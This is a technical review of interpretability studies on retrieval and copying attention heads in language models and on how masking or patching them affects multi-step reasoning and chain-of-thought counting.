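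Gema and colleagues also ranked heads with the same subtraction but with attention alone in place of $\phi_j$, and masking the top 50 on that list left a score of 0.148. About half of the gain over the copying score therefore came from changes other than measuring what the heads write, such as no longer requiring an exact match. In Gemma-3-27B, one of the five other models they tested, the attention-only list worked better than the LOCOS list. Masking its top 20 heads left a score of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS.

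The finding that the model gets fewer answers right without these heads may be circular, because they were chosen for raising the logit of the correct answer. As a check, the researchers masked the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as raising the correct logit mainly from text outside the needle. The model did about as well as it did with random heads masked. The check is imperfect because a head that lowers the correct logit when it reads the needle also gets a negative score, and masking such a head should do no harm.

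Masking LOCOS heads also lowers accuracy on tasks with several steps, such as BABILong, which scatters facts about moving people and objects through a long story. To locate a football, for example, the model may have to combine the facts that Daniel picked it up and that he then went to the kitchen. With 50 LOCOS heads masked, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on these questions fell from 0.62 to 0.20, a sharp drop like the one on MuSiQue. Gema and colleagues don't mention a CoT prompt for either benchmark, so we can't tell from these results whether writing out steps would have made the model more or less dependent on the heads.

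The best definition depends on the model as well as the task. On MuSiQue, masking the copying heads hurt performance more than masking the LOCOS heads in Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B. On BABILong, masking the copying heads slightly raised accuracy in three of the six models, while masking the LOCOS heads lowered it in all six. One explanation is that answers to MuSiQue questions often repeat names from the text, while a BABILong story names all the possible locations many times, so finding a matching word doesn't help.

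### Why simple sums survived

Gema and colleagues report that masking the LOCOS heads left arithmetic at its normal level. Their test measured quite different abilities from the Mistral experiment, in which masking retrieval heads eliminated the benefit of CoT on GSM8K, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The arithmetic questions were single additions and subtractions, such as "What is 47 + 23?" The model had to read two numbers from a very short question and produce a third. It didn't have to find the right numbers among others or reuse an intermediate result. The paper mentions no CoT prompt for these questions. Its listed settings limit responses to 50 tokens, and if that limit applied here too, the model had little room to write out steps.

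The paper's charts also show only the average accuracy across the sums and two tests of remembered facts, so a drop limited to arithmetic would appear at a third of its size. Most two-number sums should be easy for a model of this kind, so mild damage might not lower its accuracy on them at all.

The result makes it less likely that the GSM8K collapse occurs in these models because masking retrieval-related heads destroys the ability to calculate. It can't rule out that explanation for Mistral, where the researchers masked other heads with another method. The LOCOS heads might still be essential for a word problem, in which the model has to recognize that "three pairs at $16.50" calls for multiplication and then find the product again two sentences later. Running GSM8K with and without CoT while masking the same LOCOS heads would allow a direct comparison.

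### Heads that are copying at a given token

The definitions so far give each head one score, averaged over many texts, and the experimenter masks the same heads at every token. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, scored heads separately at each token. A head counts as active if its attention peaks on a needle token and the model then writes that token. The needle was "The magic word is" followed by a long random string of letters and digits that no model could have memorized.

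In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads were active at a time, with a standard deviation of nearly 8. The set of active heads changed quickly. The researchers measured the overlap between two sets by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The average for consecutive tokens was 0.28, so if 13 heads were active at each of two consecutive tokens, about 6 would be active at both. Over the whole test, 238 of the model's 1,024 heads were active at least once.

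Llama's active heads had a similarity of 0.35 with the top 20 heads on the ordinary list, 0.21 with the top 50 and 0.12 with the top 100. Lin and colleagues interpret this fall as a sign that a fixed list, even a longer one, misses most of the active heads.

However, the similarity has to fall when the list is much longer than the set of active heads. If all 13 active heads were on a list of 100, the result would be only 13/100, or 0.13. The actual value for Llama was 0.1236. Two sets that include a list of 100 have at least 100 heads between them, so a similarity of 0.1236 means that they share at least 12.4 heads on average. Nearly all of the active heads were therefore on the list. The same calculation for every model and list length gives these minimum numbers:

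| Model | Active heads per token | In the top 20, at least | In the top 50, at least | In the top 100, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 7.0 | 10.5 | 12.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 | 6.3 | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 9.2 | 15.1 | 18.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 6.1 |

Those of Llama's 238 heads that fall outside the top 100 can only have been active rarely. So the active heads change from token to token, but mostly within the ordinary list. This is reassuring for the older ablations, because masking the top 50 disables at least three-quarters of the heads that are copying at a typical token, at least on the needle test, and masking the top 100 disables about nine-tenths or more. But it also disables many heads that are doing something else at that moment, which may be one reason masking many heads makes models incoherent.

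The ablation by token works in two passes. The model first processes the text normally, and the experimenter notes which heads are active and discards the token it produces. The model then produces the token again with those heads masked. On the needle test, this reduced Llama-3.1-8B's performance far more than masking the same number of top heads from the ordinary list or the same number of random heads. In a second version, accuracy fell from 100% to zero as the researchers increased the number of active heads they masked to 20, which is more than the average number active. Other heads from the top 20 of the ordinary list then began to copy, but too few to prevent the drop in accuracy.

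Lin and colleagues infer that the active heads are irreplaceable. But the comparison favours that result, because the experimenter selects the active heads after seeing them attend to the right token, while some heads on the fixed list are idle at that point. The scoring is also strict. One wrong character in the identifier makes the whole answer wrong, so even a small risk of error at each token adds up.

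A model's final hidden state, the last residual stream before the output, seems to indicate which heads will copy next. A small network that read this state predicted fairly well which heads were active at the same token (with an F1 score of 80 to 86 out of 100, depending on the model). The state also correlated strongly with the heads' activity one and two tokens later. Lin and colleagues see this as evidence of planning. A simpler explanation may be that the state reflects copying already under way, and a model partway through copying an identifier is likely to continue.

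They also tested whether choosing different heads at different moments improves results. In HotpotQA, another benchmark of multi-hop questions, they hid the source text from the model and used the attention of five heads to decide which passages to reveal when the model became uncertain. With heads predicted for that moment, Llama-3.1-8B reached an F1 score of 55.9, compared with 51.0 for a fixed five from the ordinary list and 32.6 with no text. The fixed five did better by 3.9 points in Llama-3.2-3B, and the difference was under 2 points in the other three models.

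Answers to HotpotQA questions don't always repeat the text, so for these questions the researchers replaced the copying test with a share of attention. If $G$ is the set of tokens in the supporting facts, and $C$ is the whole context except for the first few tokens and the most recent ones, a head's score at step $t$ is

$$\frac{\sum_{j \in G} A_{tj}}{\sum_{j \in C} A_{tj}}$$

Lin and colleagues leave out the first tokens because many heads attend to them regardless of content. Masking the top-scoring heads at each token again lowered F1 much more than masking a fixed list of heads or random heads. They show these results in charts for three models and don't compare answers with and without CoT.

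The score would also suit only part of that comparison. It counts attention to the supporting facts in the document but excludes the most recent tokens, where a model's latest reasoning step would be. A head that carried "Kenya" from one written sentence to the next would not score for doing so. But an experimenter could adapt the token-by-token method by treating the model's own earlier steps as the needle, masking heads only at the tokens where they copy from those steps, and comparing the damage with that from masking heads as they copy from the question.

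## Heads selected for their effect on reasoning

The studies discussed so far select heads by how they retrieve, then measure how much reasoning suffers without them. Researchers can also start with reasoning that a model gets right and look for the heads it depends on, whatever those heads do. If chain of thought depends mainly on copying heads, this method should find mainly those heads. In practice, it has found broader sets, including heads that a model needs for bare arithmetic. Without its selected heads, one model could still copy whole phrases, but it took them from the wrong part of the prompt.

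### Reasoning about things that don't exist

In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) made an early search of this kind in Llama-2-7B. They used PrOntoQA, a benchmark of logic puzzles about invented things such as impuses and jompuses. A model can't have learned about these things in training, so it has to get the facts from the prompt.

One puzzle states that jompus is wooden, that impus is jompus and that Stella is impus, and asks whether Stella is wooden. Before it come six worked examples, each with its reasoning written out in the same pattern. If the model follows the pattern, it writes five short sentences, which the researchers split into ten subtasks numbered from 0:

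| Sentence | Subject | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Stella is impus. | 0: decision | 1: copying |
| Impus is jompus. | 2: decision | 3: copying |
| Stella is jompus. | 4: decision | 5: inference |
| Jompus is wooden. | 6: decision | 7: copying |
| Stella is wooden. | 8: decision | 9: inference |

A decision step chooses what the next sentence is about. Copying completes the sentence with a fact from the question, and inference combines two facts into a new one. The paper calls inference "inductive reasoning", though logicians would call it deduction. Llama-2-7B got every sentence and the final answer right in only 35.9% of these puzzles, so the researchers measured the effect of removing heads only on the steps that the intact model got right.

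They scored heads differently for each kind of step. For copying, the score is the share of attention that a head gives to the word it should copy. Unlike the copying score of Wu and colleagues, this score counts attention to that word even when the head attends more to another word. For decisions and inferences, they used activation patching, which replaces an internal value in one run of a model with the value from another run.

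Take a prompt of the form "A is B. B is C. A is", which the model should complete with C. At one position $l$, the researchers replace the output of every head with an average taken from other texts. This disturbs the prediction. They then restore the normal output of a single head $h$ and check how far the prediction recovers. If $P$ is the intact model's distribution over the next token, $P_l$ the distribution with all heads replaced, and $P_{l,h}$ the distribution with head $h$ restored, then

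$$\text{inference score of } h = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{l}\frac{D(P, P_l) - D(P, P_{l,h})}{D(P, P_l)}$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and $l$ runs over the two mentions of B and the mention of C. If replacing all the heads produces a divergence of 2.0 and restoring one head brings it down to 1.5, that head scores 0.25 at that position.

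By this formula, a head that makes no difference scores zero. Yet 475 of the model's 1,024 heads scored between 0.305 and 0.315, so the researchers presumably shifted or rescaled the scores. They could remove heads in this middle group with little harm, while heads with much higher or lower scores mattered. That makes sense if a score in the middle of the range means no effect, and if restoring a head with a very low score pushes the prediction further from normal.

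### How many heads a step needs

Dutta and colleagues started from the middle of the range and removed as many heads as they could while keeping about 90% of the correct answers. They replaced the removed heads' outputs with averages because zeros had disrupted the model too much in early tests. They could remove 475 to 663 heads, depending on the subtask, and keep 88% to 100% of the correct answers.

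The model was most sensitive when it chose the first word and when it drew the first inference. At the first word, it had no earlier step to continue from. The first inference, that Stella is jompus, is the only conclusion that doesn't appear in the prompt, since the question contains the words "Stella is wooden".

Between 361 and 549 heads remained for each subtask, or 35% to 54% of the model's total. That is far more than the 3% to 6% that usually count as retrieval heads, but the two findings are compatible. Masking a few per cent of heads shows that the model needs them, while removing about half the heads and testing the rest shows roughly how many are enough. A few dozen copying heads could be necessary while hundreds of others also contribute.

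The paper reports no control that kept the same number of randomly chosen heads, so it's unclear how much the scores helped to choose the right ones. The researchers also tested each step separately. If errors were independent, a ten-step chain with the accuracies in the paper would be correct about 59% of the time, so full step-by-step answers would probably need more heads than these figures suggest.

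Most of the important heads mattered for all three kinds of step, and this overlap is the result that bears most on the retrieval hypothesis. The heads with the strongest inference scores also handled the decisions and the copying, and fewer of them were needed than of the heads selected for those subtasks. When the researchers kept only the heads that were unique to one kind of step, they found no clear specialisation. They suggest that the inference task already contains the other two, because a model has to link A to C through B, choose C as the word to write, and then copy it.

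### Where information from the prompt takes over

The researchers also concluded that Llama-2-7B starts to follow the prompt at the 16th of its 32 layers. They translated each head's output into the token it favours most, then counted how often that token follows the current one somewhere in the prompt. For invented words, such a match is very unlikely to come from training. In all ten subtasks, matches were rare in the first half of the network and common in the second. All the heads that wrote the answer into the final position were also in the second half.

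Dutta and colleagues describe this as a shift from associations learned in training to information from the context. Another of their experiments suggests that the context matters earlier. They trained a small classifier to tell from the model's internal vectors for two names whether the prompt links them, denies a link or doesn't mention one. When tested on names that weren't in its training data, the classifier did best on vectors from layers 10 to 15. So the model has already connected "impus" with "jompus" before the halfway point. The change around layer 16 may be only that heads begin to write this information in a form that can be read as a next word.

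The researchers traced the answer back to its source. They started from the heads that write the answer, found the positions those heads attend to most, identified the earlier heads that had written the relevant content there, and repeated this towards the first layer. When the correct next word after "Stella is" was "impus", seven heads wrote the answer, and eight heads had collected it from the question. When the correct next word was "jompus", three heads wrote the answer. Four heads had collected it from the question, and four from the sentence "Impus is jompus" that the model had just written.

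This is some of the most direct evidence that heads read a model's own earlier steps. Across all the puzzles, such heads appeared in subtasks 4, 5, 8 and 9, and most of all in subtask 5, the first inference. In subtasks 0 to 3, the answer has to come from elsewhere because it isn't in the written reasoning yet.

The trace also suggests why ablation has found so little sign of dependence on earlier steps. Different heads read "Jompus" from the question and from the model's own sentence, so if an experimenter blocked the path from the model's sentence, the path from the question could still supply the word. This evidence is only observational, though, because the researchers followed attention and translated outputs but didn't block either path to see whether the answer changed.

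### Transplanting a chain of thought

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* uses activation patching to compare a model with and without CoT. The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, is very small, with 336 heads in 24 layers. The researchers used 32 short word problems from the SVAMP benchmark. Each prompt contained one solved example of the same type of problem, either with its reasoning or with the answer alone, and both versions included the phrase "The answer is".

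The researchers first had the model solve a problem with CoT and stored every head's output at every reasoning token. They then ran the same problem with the answer-only prompt. Just after "The answer is", they replaced one head's output with its stored output from one reasoning token and measured how far the prediction moved towards the one the model made with CoT. They repeated this for every head and every reasoning token.

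No single head moved the prediction much, so the researchers grouped the reasoning tokens by part of speech, such as numbers, nouns and verbs. They then transplanted the three best heads for every group at once, about 12 heads per problem, or 3.6% of the model's heads.

The combined transplant worked on average but not reliably. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for completely different ones, fell from 0.387 to 0.242 on average. When the researchers inserted random values instead, it was 0.402. The probability of the correct answer token rose from 45.4% to 85.5% in a problem about a man selling books, but fell from 42.9% to 5.1% in a problem about a Ferris wheel. Outputs taken from the reasoning on a different problem also moved the prediction in the right direction, though less far, so these heads probably carry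 something besides the numbers in the question.

To test whether the model relies on these heads, the researchers zeroed them and ran the model with three kinds of prompt. They also zeroed the same number of random heads, and heads chosen by how much the model's prediction changed when they were given random values. The table shows the percentage of the 32 problems the model solved, for the heads selected by divergence.

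| Prompt | No heads zeroed | Random heads | Heads selected with random values | Heads selected with CoT outputs | Excess loss over random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With CoT | 65.6 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 37.5 points |
| Answer only | 31.3 | 15.6 | 6.3 | 12.5 | 3.1 points |
| Bare equation | 34.4 | 34.4 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 25.0 points |

With CoT, the model solved 12 of the 32 problems without the random heads and none without the selected ones, a gap too large to be chance. Without the heads selected using random values, however, it solved only four, which could easily differ from zero by chance. According to the paper, this control tends to pick heads that disrupt the model in general when disturbed. Much of the collapse may therefore come from removing sensitive heads that have no special connection to reasoning.

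The selection method also makes a large effect more likely, because the researchers chose heads separately for each problem, by comparison with the model's CoT run on that problem, and then tested them on the same problem. A fairer test would choose one list of heads using some problems and zero those heads on others, as Huang did with copying heads in GPT-2.

Without CoT, the excess loss is only one problem, five solved against four, which is almost no evidence. The bare equations are more informative. A prompt such as "28.0 - 15.0 =" contains no story to search and no earlier steps to reuse, yet the excess loss was 25 points. The heads must therefore do something other than carry facts between reasoning steps. This loss is not a clean measure of arithmetic, however, because the intact model solved fewer bare equations than word problems with CoT. Many of its failures may be due to the unfamiliar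 format, which has decimals and no worked example.

It's also unclear how many of these heads are retrieval heads. The search rewards a head if its output is useful immediately after "The answer is". A head that fetches a price from the question for the first multiplication could be essential to the reasoning but have no effect at that position. Most of the selected heads were in the middle third of the network, and one head in layer 14 appeared on the lists for 21 of the 32 problems.

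### What the worked examples contribute

The researchers show three failures from the model with its selected heads zeroed. In one, the model had to work out how many 4-square-foot tiles would cover a 2-by-12-foot floor. It multiplied 2 by 12, then kept repeating the multiplication. It never divided by the tile size or reached "The answer is". With random heads zeroed instead, it correctly answered 6.

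In another case, the worked example was about John, who divides 24 cookies among 6 friends. The new problem was also about a John, who has 11 nails, needs 3 for each plank and uses 8 extra. The masked model wrote that John had 24 planks of wood and wanted to divide them equally among 6 friends. When random heads were zeroed instead, the model used the right story but got the sum wrong.

In the third failure, the model got the arithmetic wrong. In the problem, a Ferris wheel has 18 seats for 15 people each, and 10 seats are broken. The model computed 18 − 10 = 5 and gave a final answer of 2 people instead of 120.

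Of the three errors, the confusion over John is the hardest to explain as a loss of retrieval. The model could still copy, since it took the number 24, the 6 friends and the idea of an equal division from earlier in the prompt. But it had lost the ability to keep the example apart from the problem. The shared name probably contributed, because a head that retrieves earlier text following "John has" finds the cookies first. The masked model made a related error without CoT, answering a question about pages of homework with 7, the answer from its worked example.

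The same risk arises for Llama-2-7B in the puzzle about Stella. In the last worked example, impuses are sterpuses, but in the new question, impus is jompus. Once the model has written "Impus is", a head that continues an earlier pattern could retrieve either word. Dutta and colleagues found heads that attend to the answer word inside the worked examples, where it has a different role in a different puzzle. These heads were mostly in the first half of the network, and there were fewer of them in later subtasks.

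Other heads seem to use the worked examples as a guide to the form of the response. Before the model wrote the first word of its response, its average attention had small peaks on the first word of each example's response, and these peaks grew from the first example to the sixth. Those words were names such as Max and Wren, which could not be the answer to a puzzle about Sam, but they show that a response begins with an individual's name. The researchers report similar patterns for the other subtasks.

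The worked examples do not seem to teach the model which facts belong together. The classifier that detects links between two names reached about the same peak accuracy with no worked examples in the prompt as with up to four. Together with the attention peaks, this suggests that worked examples mainly help the model predict what kind of word comes next, and that the content has to come from the question and the steps already written. We would expect the failure with the two Johns if the model could still predict the kind of word but could no longer get the right content from the question and earlier steps.

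This is still an inference from attention patterns in one model and published examples of failures in another. A direct test would stop the response tokens from attending to the worked examples, either at the start of the response or only at later steps. If the examples mainly supply the form of the response, blocking them should do the most harm at the start, because after a sentence or two the model's own text might be enough to maintain that form.

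### Can a model combine facts without its retrieval heads?

If retrieving facts and combining them are separate abilities, masking some heads should stop a model from finding facts but not from combining facts it already has, and masking others should do the reverse. Ma and colleagues have the most detailed evidence on this.

The sub-questions in the CogQA dataset cover eight functions. The four basic ones are retrieval, recall of stored knowledge, understanding of meaning, and understanding of grammar. Calculation, logical reasoning, inference and decision-making rely on those four. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the sub-questions, and three human annotators checked the results.

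The classifier that links heads to functions takes as input what every head produced at the five most important tokens of an answer. For function $c$ and head output $x_j$, the head's importance is the average of

$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}_c}{\partial x_j} \cdot x_j$$

where $\hat{y}_c$ is the classifier's score for that function. A head ranks highly if its output pushes the classifier towards the right label. This doesn't prove that the model itself uses the output for that purpose. A head that merely registers the wording of a calculation question could rank highly too, so the evidence has to come from masking.

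The table gives the percentage of answers that stayed close to the intact model's answers when the researchers masked either the heads selected for each function or the same number of random heads.

| Function | Llama-3.1-8B, random | Llama-3.1-8B, selected | Llama-3.2-3B, random | Llama-3.2-3B, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 84.7 | 8.2 | 86.5 | 17.1 |
| Calculation | 83.1 | 66.2 | 69.7 | 80.1 |
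| Inference | 70.2 | 52.6 | 86.0 | 7.0 |
| Logical reasoning | 54.7 | 4.7 | 76.6 | 0.0 |
| Decision-making | 90.9 | 4.6 | 81.8 | 0.0 |

Retrieval depends heavily on its selected heads in both Llama models, but calculation doesn't. In the smaller model, masking the calculation heads did less harm than masking random ones. Masking the inference heads did modestly more harm than masking random ones in one model and far more in the other. In the larger model, the researchers identified 139 heads for inference and 59 for calculation, so retrieval seems to depend on fewer critical heads than at least some kinds of combining information.

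The table doesn't show whether the functions are independent, because each row masks only the heads selected for that function. For single sub-questions, the researchers report cross-tests only between retrieval and recall. Masking the recall heads did fairly little harm to retrieval. In Llama-3.1-8B, 75.3% of the retrieval answers survived, compared with 84.7% when random heads were masked. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.2% and 75.3%. Masking the retrieval heads left recall relatively unharmed only in Qwen3-8B.

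In an experiment that comes closer to the question, researchers masked the retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B throughout a series of sub-questions. Accuracy fell to zero on the later steps that required calculation, inference, logic or a decision. But the prompts for those steps included the model's own answers to the earlier retrieval questions. The later steps may therefore have failed because they started from wrong facts, rather than because the model can't combine facts without its retrieval heads.

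Masking the recall heads also reduced accuracy on inference, logic and decisions to zero, which makes it harder to attribute the collapse to the loss of retrieval. The paper reports no random-head result for this experiment, and the samples were probably small, since masking the heads for understanding meaning left 57.14% of the decisions correct, which matches 4 out of 7. Supplying correct answers to the retrieval questions and masking the heads only in the later steps would have given much better evidence about combining.

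### When calculation fails but copying survives

There is better evidence that calculation can fail on its own. On 100 problems from GSM8K, masking the calculation heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 82% to 38% and Qwen3-8B's from 94% to 34%. This experiment also had no random-head control. Masking 50 random heads lowered Mistral's accuracy on the same benchmark by about 11 points, so general disruption may explain some of these losses, but probably not most of them.

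In one printed example of the damage, a model with its calculation heads masked had to solve a pair of equations in which the unknown $c$ had the coefficients 27 and 4. It copied both numbers correctly and planned sensibly to multiply the first equation by 4 and the second by 27. Its only error was stating that 27 × 4 is 100.

Less evidence supports the reverse case, in which a model calculates correctly with facts it can no longer find for itself. When Wu and colleagues masked Mistral's retrieval heads, the model lost track of the prices in the question but also got 3 × 16.5 wrong. Ma and colleagues didn't mask retrieval heads on GSM8K, although their method would let them compare these heads with the calculation heads on the same problems.

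They also tried strengthening heads instead of masking them. For each head, they calculated how its average output differed between correctly and incorrectly answered questions, then shifted its output in the direction associated with correct answers. Shifting the retrieval heads gave all four models between two and nine more correct answers on 49 questions about short passages. On the 100 GSM8K problems, shifting the calculation heads added at most two correct answers, and shifting the heads for understanding meaning did no better. The Qwen models had little room to improve on those problems, but Llama-3.2-3B started at 64% and reached only 66%.

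## Counting in long lists, one item at a time

Most of the ablations so far disabled heads for the whole answer, so the reasoning could have gone wrong at any step. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* uses a task in which the model counts similar facts scattered through a long text. Every step has one correct next item, so the researchers can disable heads just before a chosen step and see whether that step fails. When the model answers directly, some of its heads read many of the facts at once, but when it reasons first, some heads fetch each fact as the model lists it.

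### Two ways to count three records

The passages come from essays by Paul Graham, with records such as "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86" inserted between sentences. Each record names a different city, and the model has to report how many records there are.

Suppose a passage contains records for Seoul, Beijing and Lima. A model that answers directly has to produce the count immediately after "Total:". At that point, some heads spread their attention over all three records, which the researchers call broad retrieval. Averaging three similar records gives much the same result as averaging six, so broad retrieval alone would not reveal the number. But the model's internal vector at the end of each record roughly encodes how many records have come so far. The heads seem to collect these rough counts, and later layers turn them into a total.

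With CoT, the model might write "1. Seoul – 86". Just before it names the second city, certain heads attend mainly to the Beijing record, and one step later to the Lima record. In this targeted retrieval, each lookup has a single target, but the model has to track which records it has already listed.

The researchers score the two patterns separately. For a direct answer, let $m_{hj}$ be the attention that head $h$ gives to record $j$ from the last token of "Total:", let $M_h$ be the sum over all $N$ records, and let $p_{hj} = m_{hj}/M_h$. The score for broad retrieval combines how much attention the records get with how evenly the head spreads it:

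$$B_h = M_h \cdot \frac{n_h}{N}, \qquad n_h = \exp\Big(-\sum_{j} p_{hj}\ln p_{hj}\Big)$$

Here $n_h$ is the effective number of records that the head attends to, which is 1 if all the attention to records falls on one of them and $N$ if it is spread evenly. A head that gives the three records 30%, 20% and 10% of its attention has $M_h = 0.6$ and $n_h \approx 2.75$, so its score is 0.6 × 2.75 / 3 = 0.55. If all 60% fell on Seoul, the score would be 0.2.

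For an answer with CoT, let $q_k$ be the position just before the model names the $k$th city and $S_k$ the tokens of that city's record in the passage. The targeted retrieval score is

$$T_h(q_k, S_k) = \sum_{s \in S_k} A_h(q_k, s)$$

where $A_h(q_k, s)$ is the head's attention from $q_k$ to token $s$. A head that gives the Beijing record 70% of its attention just before the model writes "Beijing" scores 0.7 at that step. Unlike the copying score of Wu and colleagues, neither score depends on where the head's attention peaks.

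### How much listing helps

The researchers compared answers with and without CoT in 12 models or pairs of models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4, Nemotron, GLM and Ministral families. Reasoning can be switched on and off in most of these models. The passages contained 1 to 20 records and were 1,000 to 20,000 tokens long. CoT raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points.

Most of the work on individual heads used Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The researchers also tested these models on two related tasks. In one, the model had to find the record in a given position, such as the seventh. In the other, it had to count city records and ignore similar records about flowers, or the reverse. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

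| Task | Qwen3-8B, answer only | Qwen3-8B, with CoT | Gemma-4-E4B, answer only | Gemma-4-E4B, with CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count all records | 45.3 | 96.5 | 29.2 | 79.4 |
| Count one category | 32.3 | 96.0 | 30.3 | 61.7 |
| Find the $k$th record | 13.0 | 97.7 | 26.3 | 78.0 |

Direct answers failed mainly on larger counts. Even in passages of 1,000 tokens, median accuracy across the 12 comparisons fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. The researchers suggest that broad retrieval accumulates noise. In the vectors from which Qwen and Gemma produce a direct answer, the ratio of noise to the gap between neighbouring counts was about eight times larger near ten records than near one. Most of this increase came from the gap shrinking rather than the noise growing.

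Listing items one at a time replaces one difficult estimate with many easy lookups, although the risk of error still compounds over the steps. Listing does not always help. When a 100,000-token passage contained a single record, Qwen3-32B answered correctly in 22 of 30 cases without chain-of-thought (CoT) and in 14 with it. In 12 of the 16 failures with CoT, the model reached the output limit before giving an answer.

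### Disabling heads just before a chosen step

The ablations have two advantages over masking heads throughout an answer. The researchers chose the heads on one set of passages and tested them on another, so heads that scored well by chance on the first set had no advantage on the second. They also left every head intact up to a specified position. When testing direct answers, they zeroed the heads only at the last token of "Total:", after the model had read the passage. When testing CoT, they zeroed the heads from just before a chosen item until the end of the response. If the model then names the wrong city, the cause can't be an error that built up while its heads were disabled.

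The direct counting tests used passages with one to five records, where both models often answered correctly. Zeroing Qwen's top 32 broad heads changed its count by an average of 54.5% of the true number, compared with 4.0% for random heads from the same layers. Zeroing Gemma's top six changed its count by 24.7%, compared with 6.0% for random heads. Of the previously correct answers, 67.5% of Qwen's and 33.3% of Gemma's became wrong, compared with 8.8% and 12.5% when random heads were zeroed.

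Zeroing broad heads had a much weaker effect on the two related tasks. It lowered accuracy for some values of K, but the difference from zeroing random heads was small and inconsistent. This may be a floor effect, since accuracy before the ablation was only 13% to 29%. Another possible explanation is that finding the seventh record or ignoring the flowers requires more than reading all the records at once.

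Zeroing the targeted heads gave clearer results. The table shows how often the model named the right next item when the researchers zeroed the largest number of heads for each task. The random heads again came from the same layers as the targeted heads.

| Task and model | K | No heads zeroed (%) | Random heads (%) | Targeted heads (%) | Excess loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count all, Qwen | 128 | 100 | 90 | 40 | 50 |
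| Count all, Gemma | 6 | 80 | 73.3 | 0 | 73.3 |
| Count one category, Qwen | 128 | 94.8 | 91.3 | 16.5 | 74.8 |
| Count one category, Gemma | 8 | 69.4 | 53.6 | 17.6 | 36.0 |
| Find the $k$th record, Qwen | 128 | 100 | 98.1 | 10.9 | 87.2 |
| Find the $k$th record, Gemma | 8 | 97.0 | 87.9 | 44.7 | 43.2 |

The first two rows use only ten passages per model, but the others use 79 to 94 each. Together, the rows are strong evidence that these heads help fetch the next item during written reasoning, because ablating random heads from the same layers did far less harm.

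The number of heads that must be zeroed to disrupt counting differs greatly between the models. In the main counting task, Gemma named the next city in one case out of ten with its top head zeroed, and in none with two or more zeroed. But on the two related tasks, zeroing fewer than six of Gemma's heads had mixed effects. Qwen still named the right city in at least nine cases out of ten with 64 heads zeroed. This fell to four only at 128 heads, or 11% of its total. When a few of Qwen's heads were zeroed, others in later layers began to attend more to the next record, which may be why so many had to be zeroed.

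Qwen's final totals failed sooner. With 64 targeted heads zeroed, it never gave the right total, whereas it was right 86.7% of the time with 64 random heads zeroed. The researchers disabled the heads just before the last item on the list, so a model that named this item correctly had no more records to find and only had to stop and report the total. So some of the 64 heads seem to do something besides fetching the next record, such as detecting that none remain or reading the finished list.

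Qwen's totals were right only 63.3% of the time with 128 random heads zeroed, and Gemma's fell to 43.3% with six. Accuracy on the totals is therefore a less specific measure than accuracy on the next item. In another test, the models wrote unnumbered bullet lists with their built-in reasoning switched off. Zeroing Qwen's 128 targeted heads lowered the accuracy of its totals by 30 points more than zeroing random heads did, but the 95% interval was 0 to 60 points.

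Broad and targeted retrieval are patterns of attention, and the same head can show both. Gemma's top targeted head, the fifth in layer 30, is also one of its top six broad heads. CoT may therefore change what a head attends to at each moment without changing which heads the model uses. The researchers did not zero the same list of heads with and without CoT, so their results don't show whether Gemma or Qwen depends more on these heads with CoT. They warn against directly comparing the two kinds of ablation because the tests measured different outcomes on different passages and disabled the heads for different lengths of time.

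### Reading the total from the list

Wu and colleagues masked heads throughout Mistral's answers, so the model lost access to the question and its own steps at the same time. The counting study separates these two sources at the final step. The researchers kept the list the model had written, zeroed the model's internal vectors either at every record in the passage or at every token of the list, and then had the model report the total.

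Zeroing the records did not change accuracy, which stayed at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. When the list the models had written was zeroed instead, accuracy fell to 1% for Qwen and 15% for Gemma. By the time the models gave their totals, they depended on their own text and no longer on the records.

Many of these lists were numbered, so a model could have copied the last number. The unnumbered bullet lists rule out this shortcut. Zeroing them lowered accuracy from 100% to 12% for Qwen and from 79% to 30% for Gemma. Zeroing the records also lowered accuracy this time, to 91% for Qwen and 62% for Gemma, so the models still drew partly on the passage. Zeroing a whole list is a drastic intervention, and the researchers report no control in these models that zeroed an equal amount of other text. The experiment also doesn't identify which heads read the list.

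### What "compact representations" adds

To continue a list, a model also has to track its position in it. The researchers tested this with unnumbered lists of ten cities. In one version, they replaced the model's internal vectors for the third item with those for the fourth. If the model uses the replacement vectors to track its position, it should skip the fourth city and name the fifth.

Across three positions in the list, Qwen made the expected jump in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21. When the researchers replaced the vectors with the model's own, Qwen never made the jump and Gemma made it in two trials. After the jump, the models nearly always continued correctly from the new place. This shows that the vectors guide the next lookup, but not that they hold a number, because they also contain the name of the city, and a model could find the next record by looking for what follows that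 city in the passage. The researchers acknowledge that their method transfers both kinds of information.

To measure how clearly the vectors distinguish one count from another, they also averaged the vectors for each count from one to ten, then assigned each new vector to the count with the nearest average. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. In 30 Qwen passages, this method was right for 98% of the vectors at the ends of list items, compared with 46% at the ends of records when the model answered directly. The researchers call the vectors compact because those for the same count lay close together and apart from the others.

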